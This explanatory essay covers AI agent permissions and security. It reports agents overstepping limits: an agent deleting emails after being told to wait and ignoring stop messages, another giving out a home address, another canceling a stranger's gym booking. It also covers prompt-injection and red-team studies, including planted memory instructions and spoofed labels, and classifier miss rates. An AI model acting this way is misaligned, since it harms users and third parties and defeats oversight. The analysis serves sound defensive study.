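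Locked use doesn't work with a MacBook's lid shut, according to an article reposted on longform.social. At launch it was unavailable on Windows and Linux, and in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where OpenAI had not yet released Codex's computer control at all. Computer control reached those regions in June, for both Mac and Windows, according to Furno (2026) in *OpenAI active le contrôle de l’ordinateur en Europe*. Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI bringt weitere Codex-Funktionen in die Schweiz* doesn't list locked use among the newly released features, so it is unclear whether Europeans got that too. OpenAI has since added computer control to the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains how to set it up there but has no instructions for locked use, so the current status of locked use is uncertain everywhere.

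### Browser tabs behind the lock screen

In November a researcher reported that ChatGPT had opened browser tabs on his Mac while it was locked. This could have happened without the lock failing. If locked use was on, Codex could have briefly unlocked the Mac and operated the browser from the desktop. Alternatively, ChatGPT could have used its Chrome extension, which acts inside a browser that is already running. According to Swiss IT Magazine, the extension can work across tabs in the background without taking over the browser. Since a lock screen doesn't stop running programs, the extension could have opened the tabs while the Mac stayed locked.

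So the tabs suggest that ChatGPT acted while nobody was using the Mac's screen or keyboard, but they don't show that it got past the lock. The Mac's record of unlocks would help show whether it did. Whether he had wanted the tabs opened depends on what tasks and approvals he had left in place.

The route makes little difference to the websites, because the extension can also act where the user is already signed in, such as on Gmail and LinkedIn (International Business Times, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*). On some services, opening a page marks a message as read or shows the account holder as online, so a colleague may reasonably conclude that the user is at the computer and ignoring them.

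### A presence check stops unattended work

Some agent makers have built presence checks. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which stopped working on 9 August, paused on certain sensitive websites to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. Software can check that a tab is in front or that the mouse has moved recently, but it is much harder to check that anyone has read the page.

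In May, Anthropic restricted screen control in Claude Code's command line to interactive sessions, in which a user can type replies. This excludes jobs that a script starts and no user can reply to, but a user can still open an interactive session and then leave the computer.

Claude's scheduler has a stricter rule. If a developer marks a tool as requiring user interaction, the harness requires approval for every call. Anthropic offers no "always allow" choice for these tools and says that scheduled runs which call them "stall each time". A scheduled task can change its own timing or instructions only if the user started that run by hand and approves each change.

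If Maya's agent could pass a presence check while she slept, the check wouldn't be evidence that she was there. The agent therefore has to wait for her at any step that requires the check, but she can choose which step that is. For example, if the agent can push code only with an SSH key that requires her touch, it can still commit a fix on her laptop overnight, and only the push has to wait for her.

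In the morning she may find a dozen pushes from several projects waiting for her touch. If she is in a hurry, she will probably touch the key each time without reading much. The touches would show that she was at her desk, but they would be weak evidence that she wanted each change. If her colleagues in another time zone need the fix before she wakes, she has to give the agent a key that works without a touch, and the server goes back to accepting pushes with no evidence that she is there.

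## What permission given in advance covers

Maya's agent can push at any hour with a key that works without a touch, but she hasn't necessarily agreed to every push it can make. She isn't awake to approve each one, so the agent relies on standing permission, which is approval given in advance for acts the user will not see before they happen. The scope of a standing permission is the set of acts it covers.

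Maya gave part of her permission in words, when she told the agent to fix failing tests and let the team know. The rest is in the harness's settings, where she may have saved an approval for the command "git push". The harness enforces the settings, but only the model interprets her words, and the two can permit very different things. Maya had one repaired test in mind, but that approval may cover every project on her laptop, so the agent can obey every setting and still do something she never agreed to.

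### From a goal to an act

When an agent does something unexpected in the course of a task, it is tempting to reason like this:

1. The user set a goal.
2. The act serves the goal.
3. Therefore, the user authorized the act.

An agent may be wrong that the user wants it to act, or that an action serves the user's goal. A user who types "can we fix this?" may only want an answer, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safety check that treats those words as a question, not an instruction. The same article describes an incident in which a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name on a cluster of computers and tried to delete it. That job could have been someone else's, in which case deleting it would not have served the user's goal.

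Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if whoever sets a goal authorizes everything that serves it. People don't believe this about human helpers. An office manager told to bring down the rent may phone the landlord, but may not sign a ten-year lease to get a discount.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, separates express authority from implied authority. Express authority covers what the person in charge has stated. Implied authority covers unstated steps that the task ordinarily requires, based on how a reasonable helper would understand that person's wishes. The manager has implied authority to phone the landlord, but an express prohibition takes priority, so the manager has no authority to call before Friday if the firm has said not to. The firm also can't authorize the manager to cancel a neighboring tenant's lease, because the firm has no right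 to cancel it.

Maya's instruction expressly covers the repair and the message to the team. Running the tests and committing the fix are ordinary parts of that work. No reasonable programmer would read her instruction as permission to delete the failing test, even though that would also end the failure.

The push is harder to classify. Programmers usually keep a main version of the code and try out changes on separate "branches". *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's push to the main branch as out of scope unless the user has explicitly allowed it, but not a push to a separate branch. Anthropic's safety check applies nearly the same rule by default. Under that rule, Maya's agent could push its fix to a branch for her colleagues to review, but not to the main version. But if everyone on her team routinely pushes small fixes straight to main, a human colleague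 given the same instruction would probably do so too.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had OpenClaw go through her email. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2026). The agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails anyway.

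Yue said the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She said her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw replaced the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction, and that the summary omitted her instruction. A screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing, and that by 6:03 she had told it to stop three times while it continued to issue commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer, a Mac Mini according to Fortune (2026), and shut down its processes.

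The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent later wrote that it remembered Yue's rule and had violated it. This is poor evidence that the rule was in the model's context when it deleted the emails, because Yue had just repeated the rule in her question. Compaction may also not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed something.

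Whatever the exact cause, Yue's explicit limit existed only as text for the model. The harness gave the agent its ability to run mail commands, and compaction didn't affect that. Losing the text therefore left the agent with wider permission than she had given. If the harness had blocked deletions until she approved them, the emails would have stayed in place despite the loss. To prevent a repeat, the agent saved a "hard rule" in its memory to show a plan and get approval first. A saved rule may last longer than a chat message, but the model can still fail to follow it.

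### Matt Robb's home address

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in September. Muse runs in the cloud, but it asks for permission much as a local agent does. Within a day, a stranger came to Robb's house late at night to buy the keyboard. Muse had agreed to a sale, given out the address and written "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived, all without Robb's knowledge, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

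Robb later worked out how Muse had come to share his address, according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. Muse had prepared a message template that included his pickup address, and he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". Muse then sent the message to everyone who made an offer. Robb had assumed it would check with him first.

Unlike Yue's instruction, Robb's permission was still in force, and the software applied it, but he had misunderstood its scope. When he chose "allow always", he didn't know who would ask for the address or what time they would turn up. A user who chooses "allow one time" approves a single act whose details he can check. If he chooses "allow always", he also approves any later act that the software's maker counts as the same kind. Robb would have been much less likely to misread a button labeled "send my home address to anyone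 who makes an offer".

That permission doesn't cover everything Muse did. For another item, it suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was the agent's error. Permission to answer buyers doesn't cancel a price limit. Permission to share a pickup address also doesn't seem to cover telling a stranger that Robb was at home, especially when he wasn't.

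### Andrew Bird's place on the waitlist

Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian company, used OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to book gym classes that fill up quickly. In April, the agent discovered that the gym's booking software didn't enforce its own rules and would accept reservations months too early. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class and raised the possibility of moving up. The agent canceled the place of the person at the top of the list and told Bird, "you've moved from #4 to #3 already", according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The agent described the cancellation as a test. When Bird told it to undo the change, it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

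News reports differ on what he had asked for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, while The Indian Express (2026) reports that he asked whether he could be moved. If he only asked whether it was possible, he hadn't yet told the agent to do it, and the agent could have described the missing check without exploiting it against a real person.

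If it was an instruction, the cancellation served Bird's goal but was still outside any authority the instruction implied. The place belonged to another member, so Bird couldn't have authorized the cancellation even if the agent had asked first. The booking software accepted the request only because it lacked a check, and the member hadn't consented. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, described the act as one that Bird "didn't explicitly approve" (ASD (2026)). Who is liable is a separate question.

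Few public sources describe the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists two reports, a news story by ABC News in Australia and Bird's blog post *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, which he has since deleted. Bird wrote in the post that he had given the agent permission to act for him in a real system, and that this generosity both made it useful and "gave it room to overachieve." He still thought the permissions were worth granting.

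### Modes, saved approvals and allow lists

A permission mode sets how much a harness lets the agent do without asking. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves commands and file changes. Accept edits mode lets the agent change files without asking, auto mode has a second model review riskier actions, and bypass mode removes the prompts. Each scheduled task on the desktop can have its own mode, so Maya can approve file edits in advance for her overnight task but not for her daytime sessions. If she doesn't choose a mode, the task follows her general settings.

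Anthropic advises users to run a scheduled task once by hand, watch for permission prompts and select "always allow" for each, so that the task doesn't stall later. Later runs then skip most of those prompts, and the user can review and revoke the approvals on the task's page. Rules in the user's general settings file also apply, so an approval that Maya wrote months ago for other work covers the overnight task too.

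A trial run shows only what the agent needed on that occasion. If every test passes on the afternoon Maya tries it, the agent never gets as far as pushing, so the task stalls at 02:00 on the first night that a test fails. If a test fails during the trial, she sees one push, probably a harmless one, and her approval also covers later pushes whose contents don't exist yet. She is then in much the same position as Robb, though she has seen an example.

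The breadth of a saved rule matters more than the number of rules. A rule that lets the agent run a code formatter is narrow, but one that allows any command beginning with "python" covers almost everything, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules like the Python one. The report doesn't make clear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

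According to OpenClaw's *exec approvals*, users can set OpenClaw to ask before every command, ask only about commands that aren't on an allow list, or never ask. When a command needs approval and OpenClaw can't reach anyone, a separate setting determines whether it blocks the command, runs it only if it is on the list, or runs it anyway. If the user leaves this setting out, OpenClaw blocks the command. Prompts are off by default. Users who turn them on can also choose a strict option that requires explicit approval for commands with program code written into them. Choosing "allow always" for one of these commands doesn't automatically add it to the list.

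### What approval prompts achieve

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so a careful reader would approve them too. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence of carelessness. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

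The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than programmers with their own code at stake. The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because they stayed the same throughout.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single commands. Some of those rejections will be about taste, not safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Maya could therefore exercise more judgment by reviewing one plan at 18:00 than by answering fifty prompts. But a plan can't list every step when the steps depend on which test fails.

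Experienced users also approve fewer individual steps and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions of experience. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 percent. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work.

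These were interactive sessions with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Users can monitor a 45-second turn but not a run that continues while they sleep. Someone who turns off the prompts and goes to bed gives up the chance to interrupt the agent as well as to approve its actions, and Yue's three messages show that interrupting from a phone doesn't always work.

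### Approval by a second model

Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's description of the original design, it works like this:

1. The harness allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with edits inside the project folder and anything that the user's narrow allow rules cover. On entering auto mode, it sets aside rules as broad as the Python one.
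2. It sends every other action to the classifier, together with the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with a bias toward blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the case again with step-by-step reasoning.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness turns to the user, or ends the run if it has no way to ask.

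The classifier's instructions are stricter than the legal idea of implied authority. Under them, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them.

Anthropic published error rates from several tests, and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an independent stress test with a much worse result.

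| Test material | Cases | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what employees wanted | 52 | Allowed the action | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Allowed the action | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | Allowed the command | 11% |
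| Deliberately ambiguous server-administration tasks | 128 | Allowed a risky action | 81% |

The 17 percent miss rate is the figure most relevant to what a user has authorized, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. The classifier is meant to catch agents that treat a general goal as permission for a specific act, but it made this mistake itself when one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes. It took the request as consent to a forced push, which can overwrite shared history.

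The 81 percent comes from tasks that the researchers made ambiguous on purpose, so it isn't a rate for everyday use. It does show a gap, though, because many of the risky changes were file edits, which never reached the classifier. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because the user can review them later in Git, but that doesn't help if something else uses the changed file first.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, though, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

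There is therefore a strong case for auto mode over clicking through every prompt, and a stronger one over turning the prompts off. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews each action carefully, and it still recommends human review for important changes to live systems. Maya can't review actions while she is away, so she can give blanket approval, let the task stall or use the classifier. If she uses the classifier, a model decides what her instruction covers, and she learns of any mistakes in the morning.

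A second model can also decide how long a run continues. With Claude Code's "/goal" command, the agent keeps working until this evaluator judges that the agent has met the user's condition or that the condition is impossible. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the evaluator can't run commands or read files, so it relies on what the agent has brought into the conversation. "All tests pass" works as a condition because the test output appears in the conversation, but an agent can meet "finish the project" just by claiming to have finished.

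### Experiments on agents that exceed their instructions

Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents harmless requests and recorded whether they did more than the user had authorized. In one task, the agent had to tidy a folder that contained some junk files and the only copy of passwords still in use. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted everything in the folder, including the passwords. A cautious agent would have deleted the junk and asked about the rest.

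The researchers tested whether stating the scope helps by writing 76 tasks in two versions, with and without a paragraph on what the user consented to. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with the model Sonnet 4.6, and from 0 to 17.1 percent with the model GLM-4.6. In a larger set of 500 tasks, which also varied the wording, the files and other features, the effect with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Maya should still write down what her agent may do, but she can't count on a benefit as large as in the 76-task test.

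The harness made a bigger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1 percent inside OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. Qu and colleagues tested the agents without a permission check, so 27.7 percent isn't the rate for Claude Code in manual or auto mode.

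*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, ran 10,000 harmless tasks with four harnesses and five models, and agents overstepped in 19.5 percent of them. This time OpenHands with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate of any combination, 57.2 percent. These figures aren't estimates of everyday behavior, because the sampling method deliberately favored tasks that had already led the agent being tested to overstep, and the researchers added small nudges toward overstepping. But they do cast doubt on the idea that one harness is safe whichever model it runs.

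One task in the follow-up required the agent to move an old database to a new format. All four agents that the researchers show opened a file of live passwords and copied them into their output, though references to the stored passwords would have worked. The copied passwords helped the new script work, so a user who checked only whether it ran would have noticed nothing wrong.

More recent results for Claude Code are better. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents at several boundaries, running each agent 15 times at each one. When a service refused access, Claude Code stopped and reported the refusal in all 15 runs. When the available route was destructive, it asked a person in 11 of the 15 runs, and it never destroyed data or used a credential it had found. With so few runs, a true failure rate of nearly one in five could still produce no failures.

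### Holding back what the user can't undo

A harness can let the agent do whatever the user can reverse and hold the rest for the user to decide, so it doesn't have to predict what the user would approve. For example, the agent can write an email but leave it in the drafts folder, where the user can read it before deciding whether to send it. Maya could let her agent push to a separate branch, which she can delete, and keep the message to her colleague as a draft. The colleague would then hear about the fix only after Maya woke up.

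In Meta's tests, an agent codenamed Hatch reportedly changed the password of an employee's health-tracking account and, in another incident, sent an email without permission. Meta then added a "hard gate" that makes Hatch pause for approval before certain sensitive actions, according to Kumari in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*. Kumari expects that users may eventually give separate permissions for reading, drafting and sending.

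Such a rule might not interrupt often. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible. Claude made that estimate from individual actions, usually without information about what happened before or after, so it may have missed cases where the harm depended on context.

A harness can also make more acts reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a design in which the harness rolls back a command if the approver, which can be a model, rejects it, and tells the agent why. Another design in the same comparison, YoloFS, blocks nothing. It gives the agent a summary of the changes after each command and holds the results for the user to accept or discard. Both designs work for files on a disk that the harness controls, but neither can recall an email once it has been sent.

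Reversibility limits the damage an action can do, but it doesn't show that the person consented to it. Many email services keep trashed messages for weeks, so a harness might class moving mail to the trash as reversible and let Yue's agent carry on, against her express instruction. Robb's case has the opposite problem. Sending a message to a buyer is routine, but he couldn't take back the address in it, so the harness would have to check the message's contents as well as the type of action.

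Bird's agent canceled the other member's booking before finding out that it couldn't restore it. A harness could hold any action that has no known way to be reversed, but it would first have to recognize that the request would cancel someone else's booking, and the gym's own software didn't check for that.

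## When outsiders' instructions direct the agent

Yue, Robb and Bird each had trouble with an agent that was following their own instructions, but an agent that reads email, web pages or comments can also end up following a stranger's. Suppose Maya's project is public and anyone can report a bug. At 02:00 her agent opens the latest report to find out why a test is failing. In it, a stranger has asked whoever fixes the bug to include the computer's configuration files in the reply. The stranger can't log in to Maya's laptop to read those files, but the agent can read them and post them in its reply.

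In prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An agent that complies is a confused deputy, a program that mistakenly uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, recorded statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user typed the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

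Hardy thought the trouble was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources" and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. He couldn't find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests.

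Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorize their holder to use it. Under that scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and he didn't have one.

In Maya's case, the agent corresponds to the compiler, her credentials to the permission to write to the system directory, and the bug report to the file name that the user typed. But the agent is in a worse position than the compiler, because Tymshare's user could choose only where the debugging output went, while whoever writes the bug report can propose both the action and its target.

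Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too. They would solve part of Maya's problem. If the run held a reference only to the project folder, the agent couldn't read her configuration files. But her task also requires the agent to push code and send a message, and a stranger's text can lead it to misuse those powers. A programmer had specified which capability Hardy's compiler should use for each output, but the model in Maya's agent chooses while it runs, after reading the stranger's text along with her instructions.

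### One stream of text

A database can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so it never executes the name, even if the name contains a command. A language model, however, receives everything the harness sends it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces its next output from the whole sequence.

Harnesses label the parts of the model's input by source, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the labels are tokens like the rest of the input, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that no software enforces. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which outside text imitates the labels, so the model mistakes it for something the user wrote.

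Telling the model to ignore every instruction in the material it reads would make the agent much less useful. Maya wants it to follow the project's setup guide and to take account of a colleague's comment asking for a different fix. A hostile paragraph may be worded just like the guide or the comment. The difference is who wrote it and whether Maya would agree to it, which the model often can't tell from the words alone.

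*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prompt injection is a structural feature of these agents rather than a fixable bug. That is a good reason to doubt any guarantee against it, but training can still make successful attacks rarer.

### Two weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week test, led from Northeastern University, in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a command line. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They ran on isolated virtual machines in the cloud, so they held fewer of their owners' credentials than an agent on a personal laptop would.

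The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners. One researcher said his request was urgent and got an agent to give him a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email but sent the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for the email instead.

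In a third test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the permanent user ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

In one attack, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and so could change the agent's behavior without having to persuade it again. The researcher later added rules for special days, which the agent followed by trying to shut down other agents, removing people from the server and sending unauthorized emails. It also shared the link with a second agent without being asked.

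Other attempts failed. One agent repeatedly refused to alter stored emails. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim. They then confirmed their decision by asking the owner on Discord, even though the impostor would have controlled that account if the story had been true.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, and a single case is enough for that. They didn't estimate how often the failures occur, and their participants were trying to cause them.

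### How often attacks succeed

Published attack success rates vary widely, and much of the variation comes from differences between the tests. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no more than 1 percent of the attacks in two established benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the same two models ran inside OpenClaw on the paper's own test cases, more than 60 percent of attempts to plant a lasting instruction succeeded.

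To build those cases, the researchers had a model invent ordinary tasks, hostile text, and the files and simulated websites each task needed. They tried the results on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro and kept cases in which the attack worked, at a cost of less than ten cents per success. Testing with attacks that have already succeeded once leads to high attack success rates, and probably makes OpenClaw look worse than harnesses that weren't used to select the attacks.

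Of the final 330 cases, 300 concern files the agent keeps between sessions, such as its memory, standing instructions, description of its own personality, and skills. Half of these test planting, which succeeds if outside text gets the agent to save a hostile instruction or install a hostile skill. The other half start with the hostile material already in place and test whether the agent carries out the harmful action during a later, innocent task. A lasting takeover needs both steps, so neither success rate alone gives the chance of a takeover. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with each harness at its default settings.

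| Harness | Planting succeeded | User's task completed | Planted text led to harm | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.0% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 81.3% |
| Nanobot | 56.7% | 73.3% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| NemoClaw | 60.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% | 71.3% |
| ZeroClaw | 18.7% | 75.3% | 30.0% | 64.0% |
| SeClaw | 6.0% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 56.7% | 21.7% | 50.0% |

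NemoClaw, ZeroClaw and SeClaw are all presented as security-oriented, but NemoClaw did hardly better than OpenClaw. SeClaw, which comes from the same lab as the benchmark, resisted most attacks but failed at many of the users' tasks. ZeroClaw's planting result is the most encouraging in the table, because it blocked far more attacks than OpenClaw and completed nearly as many tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, planting succeeded against ZeroClaw in 63.3 percent of cases. Claude Code's figures are based on fewer cases, because the researchers tested only its instruction file and skills.

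The remaining 30 cases test ordinary prompt injection, in which the agent reads hostile text and does the harm in the same session. Codex with GPT-5.4 fell for the attack in seven cases and Claude Code in five. Codex did much worse when the attack planted a note for later, failing 65 percent of the time, possibly because saving a note looks less dangerous than sending out a password. The note may still lead the agent to send out a password a week later.

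In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five products derived from it. The cases fall into 13 categories that follow an intrusion from early reconnaissance to business disruption. They found substantial security risk in all six products. Attacks on credentials succeeded 85.71 percent of the time in Tencent's QClaw. Reconnaissance, such as listing accounts or finding sensitive files, succeeded more than 65 percent of the time on average, probably because normal administration uses the same commands.

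Some of the cases are harmful requests presented as debugging or diagnosis, so the rates partly measure whether an agent will do something dangerous when asked, rather than whether a stranger can get the request to it. The comparison between products is more informative, because it shows that the software around the model can matter a great deal. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, attacks that spread to other computers on a network succeeded 8.33 percent of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67 percent in KimiClaw.

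In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) kept the harness constant and ran 47 hostile scenarios against OpenClaw with six different models. Individual models stopped between 17 and 83 percent of the scenarios. Attempts to get outside the working folder were the hardest to stop, and the models stopped an average of 17 percent of them. The test set-up recorded these attempts without blocking them, so that figure reflects the models' own behavior.

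The researchers then put a defense in front of every tool call. It lets known-safe operations through, compares the rest with 35 patterns of risky behavior, assesses the intent behind the instruction, and requires a human's approval for high-risk operations. The best configuration now stopped 91.5 percent of the scenarios, but the lowest rate rose only from 17 to 19 percent, a difference of one scenario. The 91.5 percent figure also depends on a human being there to approve or refuse, so while Maya sleeps, it holds only if the harness treats her silence as a refusal.

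OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than the ones in these studies, and rates for current models may well be lower. But the same model had a rate of 1 percent in one test and more than 60 percent in another, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will perform elsewhere.

### What 1,440 runs add

A small risk per run matters more when there are many runs. OpenClaw's default check every 30 minutes produces 48 runs a day, or 1,440 in 30 days. Suppose that in each run there is a 0.1 percent chance that the agent meets hostile text and obeys it. That would be the case if one run in 200 met such text and one attempt in five worked. The chance of getting through a single run safely is 0.999. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,440 times, about 0.24, so the chance of at least one successful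 attack is:

1 − 0.999^1440 ≈ 0.76, or 76 percent.

With one run a night, the same arithmetic gives about 3 percent for the month. Maya could hardly start and watch 1,440 runs herself, and if she did, she might notice a strange command and stop it. When the agent runs unattended, her time no longer limits the number of runs, and she can't catch an attack in progress.

The 0.1 percent risk per run is an assumption, and the runs are probably not independent. The same agent reads the same inbox with the same model, so if it resists a message once, it will probably resist it again. In an extreme case, one user in a thousand has an agent that follows outsiders' instructions on every run, and nobody else's agent ever does. The average risk would then be 0.1 percent for a whole month as well as for a single run. The risk also varies between runs, because many half-hourly checks find nothing new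 to read.

Other departures from the assumptions raise the risk. Attackers can revise text that fails, and they can afford to because a working attack costs ten cents. A successful attack may also plant an instruction that the harness loads into every later run. The 76 percent figure reflects only whether an attack succeeds at least once, not how many of the remaining runs then follow the attacker's instructions.

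### Malicious add-ons

Users can extend OpenClaw with skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A hostile skill has an advantage over a hostile email because the user chose to install it and the agent treats its contents as instructions to follow. Li and colleagues describe skills on ClawHub that presented stealing credentials and installing malware as routine setup steps. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a report by the security company Trend Micro on malicious OpenClaw skills that spread Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs.

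The scale is harder to establish. Snyk, which sells security tools, reported in the headline of a February study that it had found prompt injection in 36 percent of skills, along with 1,467 malicious payloads. Cisco reported that 26 percent of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability, a figure that Wang and colleagues repeat in their survey. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, so careless developers rather than criminals may have written most of the skills in Cisco's count.

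The user may not be the one who installs the skill. In one *AutoRedClaw* case, the user wanted a comparison of two suppliers' proposals, and text on one proposal's web page led the agent to install a skill designed to steal login tokens. In most harnesses, hostile skills were harder to plant than hostile notes because the agent has to fetch a package and put it in the right place. Once installed, they were effective, leading to harm in all 30 cases with OpenClaw and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

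### The flaw in Meta's Muse

An outsider can also take over an agent without manipulating its model. On 21 September, Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher formerly of the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in the Mac app for Meta's Muse. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that malware already running under the user's account needed no special macOS permission to capture the token that controls the agent. In a demonstration, Wardle used a compromised Muse session to locate a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

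The malware thus gained powers that the user had given only to Muse. Muse's cloud system uses an intermediary to keep the user's passwords and keys away from the agent. Columbus notes that this arrangement did not fail, since the flaw was in the Mac app. But keeping passwords and keys from the agent gives little protection against someone who can give the agent orders.

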